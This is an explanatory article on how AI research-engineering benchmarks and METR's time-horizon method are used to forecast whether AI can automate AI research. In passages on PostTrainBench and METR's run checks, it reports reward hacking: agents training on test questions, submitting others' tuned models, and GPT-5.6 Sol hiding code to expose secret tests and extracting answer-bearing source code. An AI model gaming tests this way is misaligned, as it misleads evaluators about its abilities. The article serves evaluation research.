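# Using benchmarks to predict whether AI can automate AI research

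## What benchmarks are asked to predict

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Every model gets the same tasks and is scored the same way, so anyone can compare one model with another, or this year's models with last year's. AI companies, outside evaluators and forecasters now also use benchmarks to judge how close AI systems are to doing AI research themselves, which is harder than comparing models.

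*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, traces the worry about AI automating AI research to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Companies now pursue a version of this on purpose. For example, OpenAI has announced that it wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

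People want the forecast early because much of the speed-up could happen inside AI companies, out of sight until the resulting systems were already in use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that institutions take years to respond to a new technology, and faster research would leave them less time.

### What an AI researcher does in a week

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities about their work. They described a loop of forming a hypothesis, building an experiment, running it and reading the results. They said that coming up with ideas was vital but fairly quick, while coding and debugging took far longer. Coding and debugging stayed a core part of the job even for people who had taken on planning and management.

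On Monday, for example, a researcher might suspect that a different form of attention (the part of a language model that relates each word to the others) would use less computing power with little loss of accuracy. The researcher spends Tuesday and Wednesday writing it into the training code and finding out why the code crashes. On Thursday the runs start on a cluster of graphics processors, and somebody has to watch them for signs of failure. On Friday the researcher reads the results and decides whether to scale the idea up, fix it or drop it. One of Owen's interviewees had spent at least a month on variants of roughly this idea.

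Toner and colleagues divide the work between the two main research jobs at AI companies. Research engineers write and debug code, keep runs going, collect data and build the simulated environments in which models train. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. The jobs overlap a good deal. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work down more finely, into more than sixty tasks, and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

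How people divide their time has changed since Owen's interviews. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* mentions an engineer there who had not written a line of code in five months. If that is typical, people now spend less of the week writing code and more of it deciding what to try and checking the results.

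To turn a piece of this work into a benchmark task, a test designer has to package everything the model needs and write a check that a computer can run. Both are often possible in engineering. Owen showed the interviewees sample tasks from tests then under development. In one, the model had to replace the attention mechanism in a given codebase with a sparser one, retrain briefly and measure the result. In another, it had to find a timing bug in code for graphics processors. Six of the eight interviewees thought that a system able to pass such tests could automate a significant part of AI research, but they disagreed widely on how much. One said that the attention task represented 60% of their working time, and another put it at "hours or days in a multi-month project".

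The same sceptic also made the good point that the worst bugs throw no error, so the code runs but the results are wrong. A benchmark designer can plant a silent bug in a test, but telling the model to "find the bug" reveals that there is one.

Choosing a direction is much harder to test. Anthropic gives "What should the team build next quarter?" as an example of a question for its most senior staff. The answer depends on what the team knows and what its rivals are doing, and it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. Directions that nobody took have no results to examine. Researchers can test a small part of this skill. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But the systems only had to choose between two ideas they were given.

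An automatic check makes a task easy to train on as well as easy to test. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Benchmark scores are therefore likely to run ahead of AI's performance on the rest of the job, and the size of that gap can't be worked out from the scores.

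### Automation, uplift and acceleration

A forecast about AI and AI research may concern any of three outcomes, and people slide between them.

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of building better AI without people, including the engineering, the experiments and the choice of what to try. Uplift is how many times more work people get done with an AI tool than without it. AI research acceleration means AI progress going faster because AI helps with the research, whether or not the research still needs people.

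The literature uses "automation" more loosely than this. Toner and colleagues count "any use of AI that accelerates progress" in the field, while Chan and colleagues mean the use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, to any degree. Two experts who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether automation has begun.

A calculation by Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, shows how far the outcomes can come apart. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helps with nothing else. Kwa treats research output as a product of the two halves of the job:

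output = (code)^0.5 × (everything else)^0.5

Eight times the code then gives 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83 times the output per researcher. But AI progress also needs computing power for experiments, which coding agents do not supply. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher on AI risk, in which the speed of progress grows with labour to the power of 0.55. With computing power held fixed, progress would be 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77 times as fast.

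In this calculation, eight times as much code makes researchers about 2.8 times as productive and progress about 1.8 times as fast. Research automation could still be far from complete, because people do the entire non-coding half of the job without AI. The gaps between these figures are useful, but the exact values deserve little weight. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the assumptions, and a variant of the model lowers the 2.8 to about 2 if AI-written code is nearly twice as wordy as human code.

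Someone who watches only for full automation can miss a large acceleration of AI research that comes first. METR (2026) raised this objection in May to an Anthropic risk report, which had argued that the company's models posed little danger of this kind.

### What goes into a score

Most of the systems these benchmarks test are agents. An agent is a model that acts in steps. It runs a command or edits a file, checks the result, and continues until it judges the task finished. To do this, a language model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. Some sources call the scaffold a "harness".

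A scaffold can raise a benchmark score more than switching to a stronger model does. In the benchmark PostTrainBench, an agent receives an openly available language model and must improve it through further training. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reported in August that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% without any special scaffold and 44.7% inside Locus, a system from the company Intology. Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, scored 41.8%. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a chart that mixes scaffolds may show progress in either.

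A percentage score also means little without knowing how well people would do. A human baseline is the time or score of skilled people attempting the same task under the same instructions. The last condition is easy to overlook. Intology reported that Locus, given more computing power, produced models that beat the official release of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that its human developers had tuned to follow instructions. The result is impressive, but it doesn't provide a human baseline because those developers were making a general product and weren't attempting the benchmark's task.

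Good benchmarks also become saturated, which means that models solve nearly all the tasks and the scores no longer separate strong models. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests by early 2026. PostTrainBench still had room for higher scores that August, but a leading model from September 2025 had scored only 9.9%, and the best score had reached 23.2% by March 2026.

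### Three kinds of validity

A benchmark can mislead even if it has a careful scaffold, a proper baseline and plenty of room for scores to rise. Test theory has separate names for the ways this happens.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its makers say it measures. Several benchmarks of AI research skill draw their tasks from published papers, the code-sharing site GitHub, or Kaggle, which hosts data-science competitions. If a model's training data included the solutions, a high score partly measures memory rather than research skill.

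A benchmark result has external validity if it also holds on real work. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model like GPT-2 with coordinating five projects at once, with a million lines of code and no clear criterion for success. A model may have the skill that the fine-tuning task measures and still be of little use on the five projects.

A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores forecast a later outcome that is measured separately. To check this for AI research, one would record several models' benchmark scores at release, later measure how much more work researchers got done with each model, and see whether the scores had correctly predicted the order of the models and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Chan and colleagues call capability tests a "leading indicator" of automation, which is a modest claim of predictive validity. They add that the raw numbers may show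 that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

A test can predict well for a while and be poor in the other two respects. Scores on a chemistry quiz might have tracked AI research ability decently for years because the models that knew more chemistry were also better at most other things. A forecaster could use such a quiz, but could not tell when the correlation was about to end.

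### From tasks to the speed of research

Most arguments from benchmarks to the future of AI research go through the same six stages, often without naming them all.

1. Tasks. Somebody picks a set of tasks to stand for AI research. Epoch AI warns here against "streetlighting", or measuring whatever is easiest to measure.
2. Scores. Agents attempt the tasks and a program or a person marks the results. The score has to reflect the skill in question and not a remembered solution or a trick that fools the marking.
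3. A horizon or an index. Raw scores from different tests do not compare, so analysts convert them into one number. One such number is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced: the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Another is a capability index, which pools many benchmarks.
4. A trend. The analyst plots that number against release dates and extends the line.
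5. Real work. Somebody decides what point on the line corresponds to doing actual research, with its unclear goals and its other people.
6. Speed of research. Finally, a claim about work becomes a claim about how fast AI improves, which brings in computing power and every part of the job that AI has not touched.

The scenario *AI 2027*, for instance, extrapolated METR's time horizon to the point where AI would be a "superhuman coder", then forecast the automation of AI research from there. The first four stages are more or less statistics, and people can check them. The fifth relies heavily on judgment. Epoch AI similarly criticizes forecasts that extrapolate computing power instead, because they rely on "vibes" to estimate how much computing power would match the world's best researchers. Experts are deeply divided on the sixth, and Toner and colleagues think new data may not settle it because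 the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

Evaluators have limited time to get from benchmark results to a judgment about research automation. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) set out to assess whether the model would "dramatically" accelerate AI research at Anthropic, a question that also appears in the company's safety policy. METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks. One was a cut-down version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR called the evaluation preliminary.

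Another approach is to start with the pace of progress inside a company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal performance data, computing budgets and staffing figures, and conducting interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate still depends on benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmark results, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found more informative than the benchmarks.

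## Benchmarks built from AI research and engineering tasks

Researchers have built several benchmarks from AI research and engineering tasks. RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems, MLE-bench has 75 past Kaggle competitions, and PaperBench has 20 published papers whose experiments the agent must replicate. In the NanoGPT speedrun benchmark, the agent tries to reproduce known ways of training a small language model faster. In PostTrainBench, it trains a language model on its own. The benchmarks differ in how much time the agent gets, how its work is scored, which people it is compared with, and how much of the research was done before it starts.

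### Improving a given score

METR built RE-Bench to test whether agents could automate a single day of machine-learning engineering, according to its *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). On each problem, the agent gets a starting solution and a score to improve. Human experts attempt the same problems under time limits, and their results serve as a baseline for the agents.

In one problem from METR's *RE-Bench* repository, the agent starts with a script that fine-tunes a language model on 1,000 examples in 272 seconds. The agent must make the script as fast as possible without changing what it does. The raw score is the natural logarithm of the running time, so the starting script scores ln 272 ≈ 5.61, and METR's official solution, which takes 94 seconds, scores ln 94 ≈ 4.54.

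Raw scores from different problems can't be averaged. On another problem, for example, the agent repairs a damaged language model, and the score depends on the model's prediction error. RE-Bench results therefore use a common scale, on which the starting solution counts as 0 and the official solution as 1. For a script that runs in t seconds:

normalised score = (5.61 − ln t) / (5.61 − 4.54)

An agent that halves the script's running time to 136 seconds scores about 0.65. If it halves the time again, to 68 seconds, it scores about 1.3, which is better than the official solution. Because the score is logarithmic, each halving adds the same amount to it, although the first saves twice as many seconds as the second.

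*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) has many more tasks and a looser human comparison. Its 75 tasks are Kaggle competitions selected from 5,673 finished ones, including one on how mRNA vaccines degrade and one on detecting ink in ancient scrolls. The agent gets the competition's description and data, 24 hours, and a machine with one modest graphics processor (an Nvidia A10). It must train a model and submit a file of predictions. It can use a program to check whether the file is valid, but not how good the predictions are.

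The grader then places the result on the competition's human leaderboard. The main score is the percentage of attempts that would have won at least a bronze medal. A bronze requires finishing in the top 10% in a competition with a thousand teams or more, and in the top 40% in one with fewer than 250.

The people on the leaderboard often had weeks or months, while the agent has a day, but many of them competed years ago with older tools. Nobody knows how large these opposing effects are, so a medal is only a rough guide to how the agent would do against people working under the same conditions.

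### Rebuilding what others have found

Much research consists of getting someone else's idea to work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) tests whether agents can do this with 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. The agent gets each paper and some clarifications from its authors, but may not look at their code. It must write all the code for the paper's experiments and a script that runs them. The evaluators then run that script on a fresh machine to distinguish real results from numbers the agent typed in. In PaperBench's main experiments, agents had up to 12 hours and one A10 GPU.

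On most RE-Bench problems, the agent can run the scoring program while it works. In PaperBench, the agent has no single number to improve and never sees the rubric. Starace and colleagues wrote each paper's rubric with one of its original authors. The rubric is a tree with the paper's main contribution at the top, a branch for each separate experiment, and yes-or-no criteria at the ends of the branches. The 20 papers have 8,316 criteria in total, each concerning whether the code looks right, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. For example, if a branch worth 60% of the total scores 50% and the others score nothing, the agent's replication score is 30%.

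PaperBench uses a language model to grade each attempt, at about $66 a paper, because an expert needs tens of hours to grade one. When Starace and colleagues compared the model's grades with those of human graders, it reached an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 would mean full agreement. That is decent for ranking agents, but nobody yet knew how accurately the model would grade submissions designed to fool it.

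The different kinds of leaves separate writing code from getting results. Models could write plausible code for an experiment well before they could reliably make the experiment work. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on a version of the benchmark that grades only the code, but 24.4% on the full version with the same scaffold.

The NanoGPT speedrun benchmark comes from a public contest. Contestants try to train a language model the size of GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s (powerful data-centre graphics processors). They cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. Each record comes with its code, so anyone can see what changed.

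Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the first 21 records into 19 tasks. The agent gets the code of one record and tries to match the speed of the next. It may also get hints, which come as pseudocode, a description in words or a miniature paper. A run can take up to 20 hours. The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

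(old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

Suppose one record took 300 seconds and the next took 240. An agent that cuts the time from 300 to 270 seconds has recovered half the speed-up and scores 0.5. An agent that makes the code slower gets a negative score.

In 2025 the best agent recovered about 46% of the speed-up when given all the hints, and no agent averaged more than 20% without them. Zhao and colleagues also ran a test closer to a real research programme, in which the agent had to build each improvement on its own earlier code instead of the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. The experiment is worth repeating with newer models, because errors accumulate this way in real projects and most benchmarks start each task from clean code.

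Even without the hints, an agent could do well on these tasks by knowing the literature instead of inventing new techniques. METR (2026) sorted the speedrun's records by where their ideas came from. In the first 20 records, contestants mostly imported or adapted techniques that other researchers already used, and only one record used a new invention, an optimizer called Muon. (An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model during training.) From January 2025 on, a third of the records used invented ideas, but the benchmark's tasks come almost entirely from the earlier period.

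### Training a language model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the method to the agent. The agent receives a small base model, which can continue a text but has not learned to follow instructions, and has to make it do well on a given test. It has ten hours on one H100 GPU and internet access, but is given no training data or starter code. The benchmark pairs each of four base models with each of seven tests, on subjects from school arithmetic to medical advice, which makes 28 combinations.

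In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's small model Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. The base model solved none of 20 sample problems. The agent searched the web for training data, wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled the test problems, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The training hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was only 38% done. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing-file error that had kept the model from loading, and the model scored 28.7%. The agent used its remaining time to train again on 30,000 examples, which raised the score to 37.3%. A good engineer would probably have estimated the training time first, but the agent recovered sensibly.

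The overall score is a weighted average over the seven tests. The weight of each test is proportional to

1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

The official models are the versions that the developers themselves trained to follow instructions. They score 29.2% on a mathematics contest, compared with 1.7% for the base models, and 85.0% on calling software functions, compared with 1.5%. Because the gap on the mathematics contest is about a third as large, one percentage point there counts about three times as much as one on function calling.

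The official models average 51.1%. The best agent in March 2026 averaged 23.2%, about three times the 7.5% average of the untrained base models. The same base models reached 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so much of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models what an answer should look like.

Agents also beat the official models in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. As with Locus and Qwen3-1.7B, Google's score is not a human baseline, because Google was making a general product.

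Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading and submitting a model that somebody else had already tuned. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. A language model checks each run for cheating, and any run it catches gets the base model's score. Cheating that it misses raises the agent's average.

### Why the budget matters

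RE-Bench's best-known result, from 2024, is that agents did better than human experts when both had little time, and worse when both had a lot. Starace and colleagues found the same pattern a year later with PaperBench. They recruited eight people who had or were working towards doctorates in machine learning to replicate four of the benchmark's papers. They also had o1 work on the same papers for 36 hours and graded its progress at several points.

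At first, o1 scored higher than the people. It wrote a lot of code quickly, while they were presumably still reading the paper. Its score mostly stopped rising after about an hour, but the people kept improving and were scoring higher after 24 hours. On the three papers that people worked on for the full 48 hours, the best human attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1.

The AI was better than machine-learning PhDs at replicating papers in the first hour, but the PhDs were ahead by the end. The most important result for forecasting is that extra time had almost stopped helping the model. Research projects take weeks or months, so how fast an agent's score is still rising at long time budgets is a better guide to research automation than its lead at short ones.

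An agent with a flat curve could instead be run many times, which helped on MLE-bench. With one attempt at each competition, o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of them, and with eight attempts it won at least one medal in 34.1%. The second figure counts the best of the eight attempts, and outside a benchmark somebody has to work out which attempt that is. Giving a single attempt more time helped less. The older GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with 24 hours and 11.8% with 100 hours.

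In July, METR (2026) proposed the "expenditure horizon", the amount of spending at which an agent and a human have made equal progress on the same problem. The agent makes more progress than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. An advantage over comparing working hours is that spending includes the cost of computing power for experiments.

METR compared AI agents with humans on the NanoGPT speedrun. It estimated that humans spend about $2,500 to make training 1% faster, based on interviews with two leading contestants and estimates by a language model. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an expenditure horizon of $3,300, meaning that the agent and a human would each have made training about 1.3% faster after spending that amount. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300.

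These dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If a 1% improvement costs a human only $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The curves themselves are still useful without that estimate. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR ran their solutions again. The models had tried many variants of a noisy program and kept the ones that happened to run fast. Any curve that plots the best score so far will rise a little in this way, even if the agent has found no real improvement.

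The better models found real improvements, mostly small adjustments to settings. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas were good enough to accept, but described the work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". This may explain why the curves flatten. If an agent can find only some types of improvement, a second run will mostly find the same ones, however much money is spent on it.

The agent may eventually score higher than the human at every budget, so that their curves no longer cross. METR notes that if this became true of all the work at the frontier of AI research, it would meet many people's definitions of automation. Plotting score against budget can therefore give some warning of research automation, which a single score cannot.

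Newer models keep improving for much longer than those in the PaperBench experiment did. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on an optimizer variant of the speedrun. After 24 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot) had each closed about 24% of the gap between the baseline and the human record. Sonnet 5's best run ended after two days at 26.8%, while Kimi K3's lasted 3.6 days and reached 52.2%. Because the runs differed in length, it is unclear how much of the final difference is due to ability, but a one-day test would not have shown that difference.

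*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) supports a similar conclusion about scaffolds. Agents had to improve a small language model in nine ways, such as making it smaller or faster to train, while keeping its accuracy above a minimum. Each agent could run up to 100 experiments of about ten minutes each. The better systems tended to keep improving throughout, while the weaker ones often levelled off early. A simple loop that tries one change at a time and keeps whatever helps came second overall with both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, ahead of several elaborate scaffolds.

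AutoScientists, a team of cooperating agents, came first with Opus 5 but did far worse than the simple loop with GPT-6 Astra. With Astra, it used only about 30 of its 100 experiments on average. A flat or short curve may therefore reflect the scaffold more than the model's ability. Arena has no human baseline, so it can rank systems but can't show the point at which people would overtake them.

### Which suites still have room

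RE-Bench is saturated when scored as pass or fail. METR reuses the RE-Bench problems in the task suite it uses to measure models' time horizons, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists the success rates from those runs. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97% of the time. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 62% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro passed 35%.

This happened quickly. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) used RE-Bench to check for dangerous skill at AI research, and placed Gemini 3 Pro "substantially below" the alert threshold. Opus 4.6 was out by early 2026. RE-Bench's continuous scores may still separate strong models, since a pass mark would count a script that barely passes the same as one that runs twice as fast. But RE-Bench has only seven problems, and the same runs put GPT-5.3-Codex at 25%, below the older GPT-5 at 38%,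 which is unlikely to reflect their real order as engineers.

On MLE-bench, the best agent at launch in 2024 won medals in 16.9% of competitions. A year later, *The FM Agent* (2025) reported an agent that came top of the leaderboard in 33 of the 75 competitions. *EurekAgent* (2026) reported an agent that won medals in six of seven competitions (85.71%) sampled from the benchmark's 22 easiest. The agent attempted each competition once, and one more failure would have lowered its score to 71%. The easy competitions are probably close to saturated, but this sample doesn't show whether the 53 harder ones are too.

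Memorisation is a growing problem for MLE-bench because winning solutions to its competitions are public. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues tested for it in 2024 by rewriting the descriptions so that a model would not recognise the competitions. GPT-4o's score went from 8.5% to 8.4%, which suggests that it was not relying much on memorised solutions. But newer models have had two more years of public solutions to learn from.

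When PaperBench was released, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main experiment, at 21.0%, and o1 scored 13.2%. Their order reversed under a new scaffold that kept models from stopping early, with o1 rising to 24.4% and Sonnet falling to 16.1%. Models have improved so much since then that these scores can't be used to predict how a current agent would do.

On Prime Intellect's version of the speedrun, Claude Fable 5 has closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record, compared with 39.4% for Opus 4.8 and 8.1% for GPT-5.5. METR's July estimates used the two weaker models, so they are likely too low for today's best agents. The speedrun can't saturate in the ordinary way, because the fastest possible time is unknown and contestants can keep setting new records. The answers to the 19 reproduction tasks, however, are all public, and when METR started runs from an old record, it found signs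 that models had learned later solutions from their training data. A high score on those tasks today would therefore be hard to interpret.

Scores on PostTrainBench have risen faster than on any other suite with recent results. The best agent was 28 percentage points behind the official models in March 2026 and about 6 points behind in August, when the Locus scaffold reached 44.7%. Passing the official models would not saturate the benchmark, because their score is not an upper limit.

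### What the tasks leave out

In all five suites, a person chose the goal and the measure of success before the agent started. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tasks exclude much of research. An agent can improve a score by trial and error, but it cannot use trial and error to choose which hypotheses are worth testing or to decide what evidence would settle a question. Chan and colleagues similarly argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most benchmarks test software engineering and few test how well AI generates and ranks research ideas.

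The tasks are also small. A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, so an agent can try hundreds of ideas and quickly see which ones work. According to METR, AI companies can spend millions of dollars on computing power to find out whether a change to pretraining helps a leading model. Their researchers have to use small experiments, which may mislead them, to choose the few ideas that deserve a large test.

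| Suite | Part of the research job it samples | What people settled beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Improving code or a model in about a day | The problem, the starting solution and the score |
| MLE-bench | Building a predictive model from data | The question, the cleaned data and the score |
| PaperBench | Turning a written method into working experiments | The idea, the experiments and the expected results |
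| NanoGPT speedrun benchmark | Implementing a known speed-up or, without hints, finding one | The starting code, the target and, with hints, the idea |
| PostTrainBench | Finding data and training a small model | The base model and the test it should do well on |
| None of the five | Choosing the question, deciding what evidence would answer it, and picking ideas for large-scale tests | Nothing |

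## How a time horizon is measured

METR's time horizon puts tasks from different benchmarks on one scale, the time they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR also reports an 80% time horizon, defined the same way.

The scale makes sense only if models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the time a task takes people strongly predicts whether a model succeeds at it. A likely reason is that agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any one of them. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never repairs a mistake, would finish a ten-step job about 90% of the time but a hundred-step job about 37% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues,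 2025), the full paper on the method, attributes much of the growth in horizons to agents becoming more reliable and adapting better to their mistakes.

### Choosing tasks and timing people

The task set that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. Of these, 157 come from HCAST (a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks), 5 come from RE-Bench, and 66 are very short tasks (METR, 2026). The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours.

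These are well-specified tasks, meaning they are self-contained and have clear instructions and a success test that a computer can run. Each must also be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives debugging a complex system as the typical long task. Each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

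To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt it. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

When several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For two people, this means multiplying the times and taking the square root. If one person took 2 hours and the other took 8, the task's length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average would be 5. The geometric mean reduces the influence of a single slow attempt and suits METR's method, which works with the logarithm of time. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimated that ordinary averages would make the task times about 25% longer.

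METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. If a third person had given up on the same task after 10 hours, its length would still be 4 hours. METR's reason is that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But a failure after 10 hours is also some evidence that the task is long, so leaving out such failures tends to make tasks look shorter than they are.

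If no human has completed a task, either because everyone failed or because nobody tried, a researcher estimates how long it would take, sometimes with an expert's help. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 set. The task lengths that matter most for today's best models are therefore mostly estimates.

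### Running the models

METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as being unable to call a tool properly because of how it was set up. It starts the larger set of test tasks only after this step.

METR launches six independent runs of each task, although its March 2026 post gave eight as the typical number. Each run has limits on time and tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The roughly one thousand runs could in theory finish in a day, but the evaluation takes at least a week or two because the software breaks down or METR finds that a task needs fixing.

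Every run ends as a pass or a fail. Before accepting the automatic result, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish and looks for reward hacking. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores.

How METR scores runs in which a model cheats can greatly affect the model's measured success rate. Suppose a model passes a task in four runs out of six, but cheats in two of the four. Its success rate is 67% if METR counts the two cheating runs as successes, 33% if it counts them as failures, and 50% if it excludes them. None of these options is obviously right, since a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly.

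Cheating made the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR warned that the resulting time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

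### Fitting the curve

METR now has a success rate for each task and a human time for each task. It fits a curve that connects the two, separately for each model. Write t for the human time and p for the model's chance of success. The curve is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The left side is the log-odds of success. A chance of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 1 = 0. A chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

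The right side has two numbers to estimate. If t is in hours, a is the log-odds of success on a one-hour task, because log₂(1) = 0. The slope, b, is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. Setting the left side to 0 and then to ln 4, and solving for t, gives the two horizons:

50% time horizon = 2^(a/b)

80% time horizon = 2^((a − ln 4)/b)

For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of b = 0.6 has a = 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, because 8 = 2³. Its 80% horizon is 2^((1.8 − 1.39)/0.6) ≈ 1.6 hours, about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

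The same curve gives the model's chance of success at any length:

| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

The decline is gradual. The model fails about one in seven of the one-hour tasks, yet it passes almost a quarter of tasks that take a person 32 hours. With a steeper slope of b = 1, the same 8-hour model would have an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. (METR writes the curve with natural logarithms, so a slope of 0.6 here is 0.6 / ln 2 ≈ 0.87 in its notation.)

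A program estimates a and b by searching for the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Tasks from the same family, such as several versions of one puzzle, count for less because doing well on one usually means doing well on the others. Each task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of the family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as 4 unrelated tasks.

The curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement of reliability. If a new model gets better at very long tasks and stays the same on short ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at anything. The method also assumes that the log-odds fall linearly as log₂(t) rises. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxes this assumption.

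METR reports a 95% confidence interval with each horizon. A program draws task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks. It fits the curve to this new sample and repeats the process many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It mostly shows how different the horizon could have been if METR had chosen other tasks of the same sort. For many models, the interval runs from about half to about twice the estimate.

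### From a horizon to a doubling time

To find the trend, METR takes the models that were the best when they were released, plots their horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, and fits a straight line. If the line rises from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year, the horizon has doubled three times, so the doubling time is four months.

The doubling time is less sensitive to errors than any single horizon. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as they should, every horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although the horizons changed much more. An error that affected only the longest tasks would be more serious, because it would change the horizons of the newest models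 but not those of older ones.

The first version of the measurements, TH1, came out in March 2025 with about 170 tasks. The best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, rising from a few seconds for GPT-2 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The data also showed signs of faster growth since 2024.

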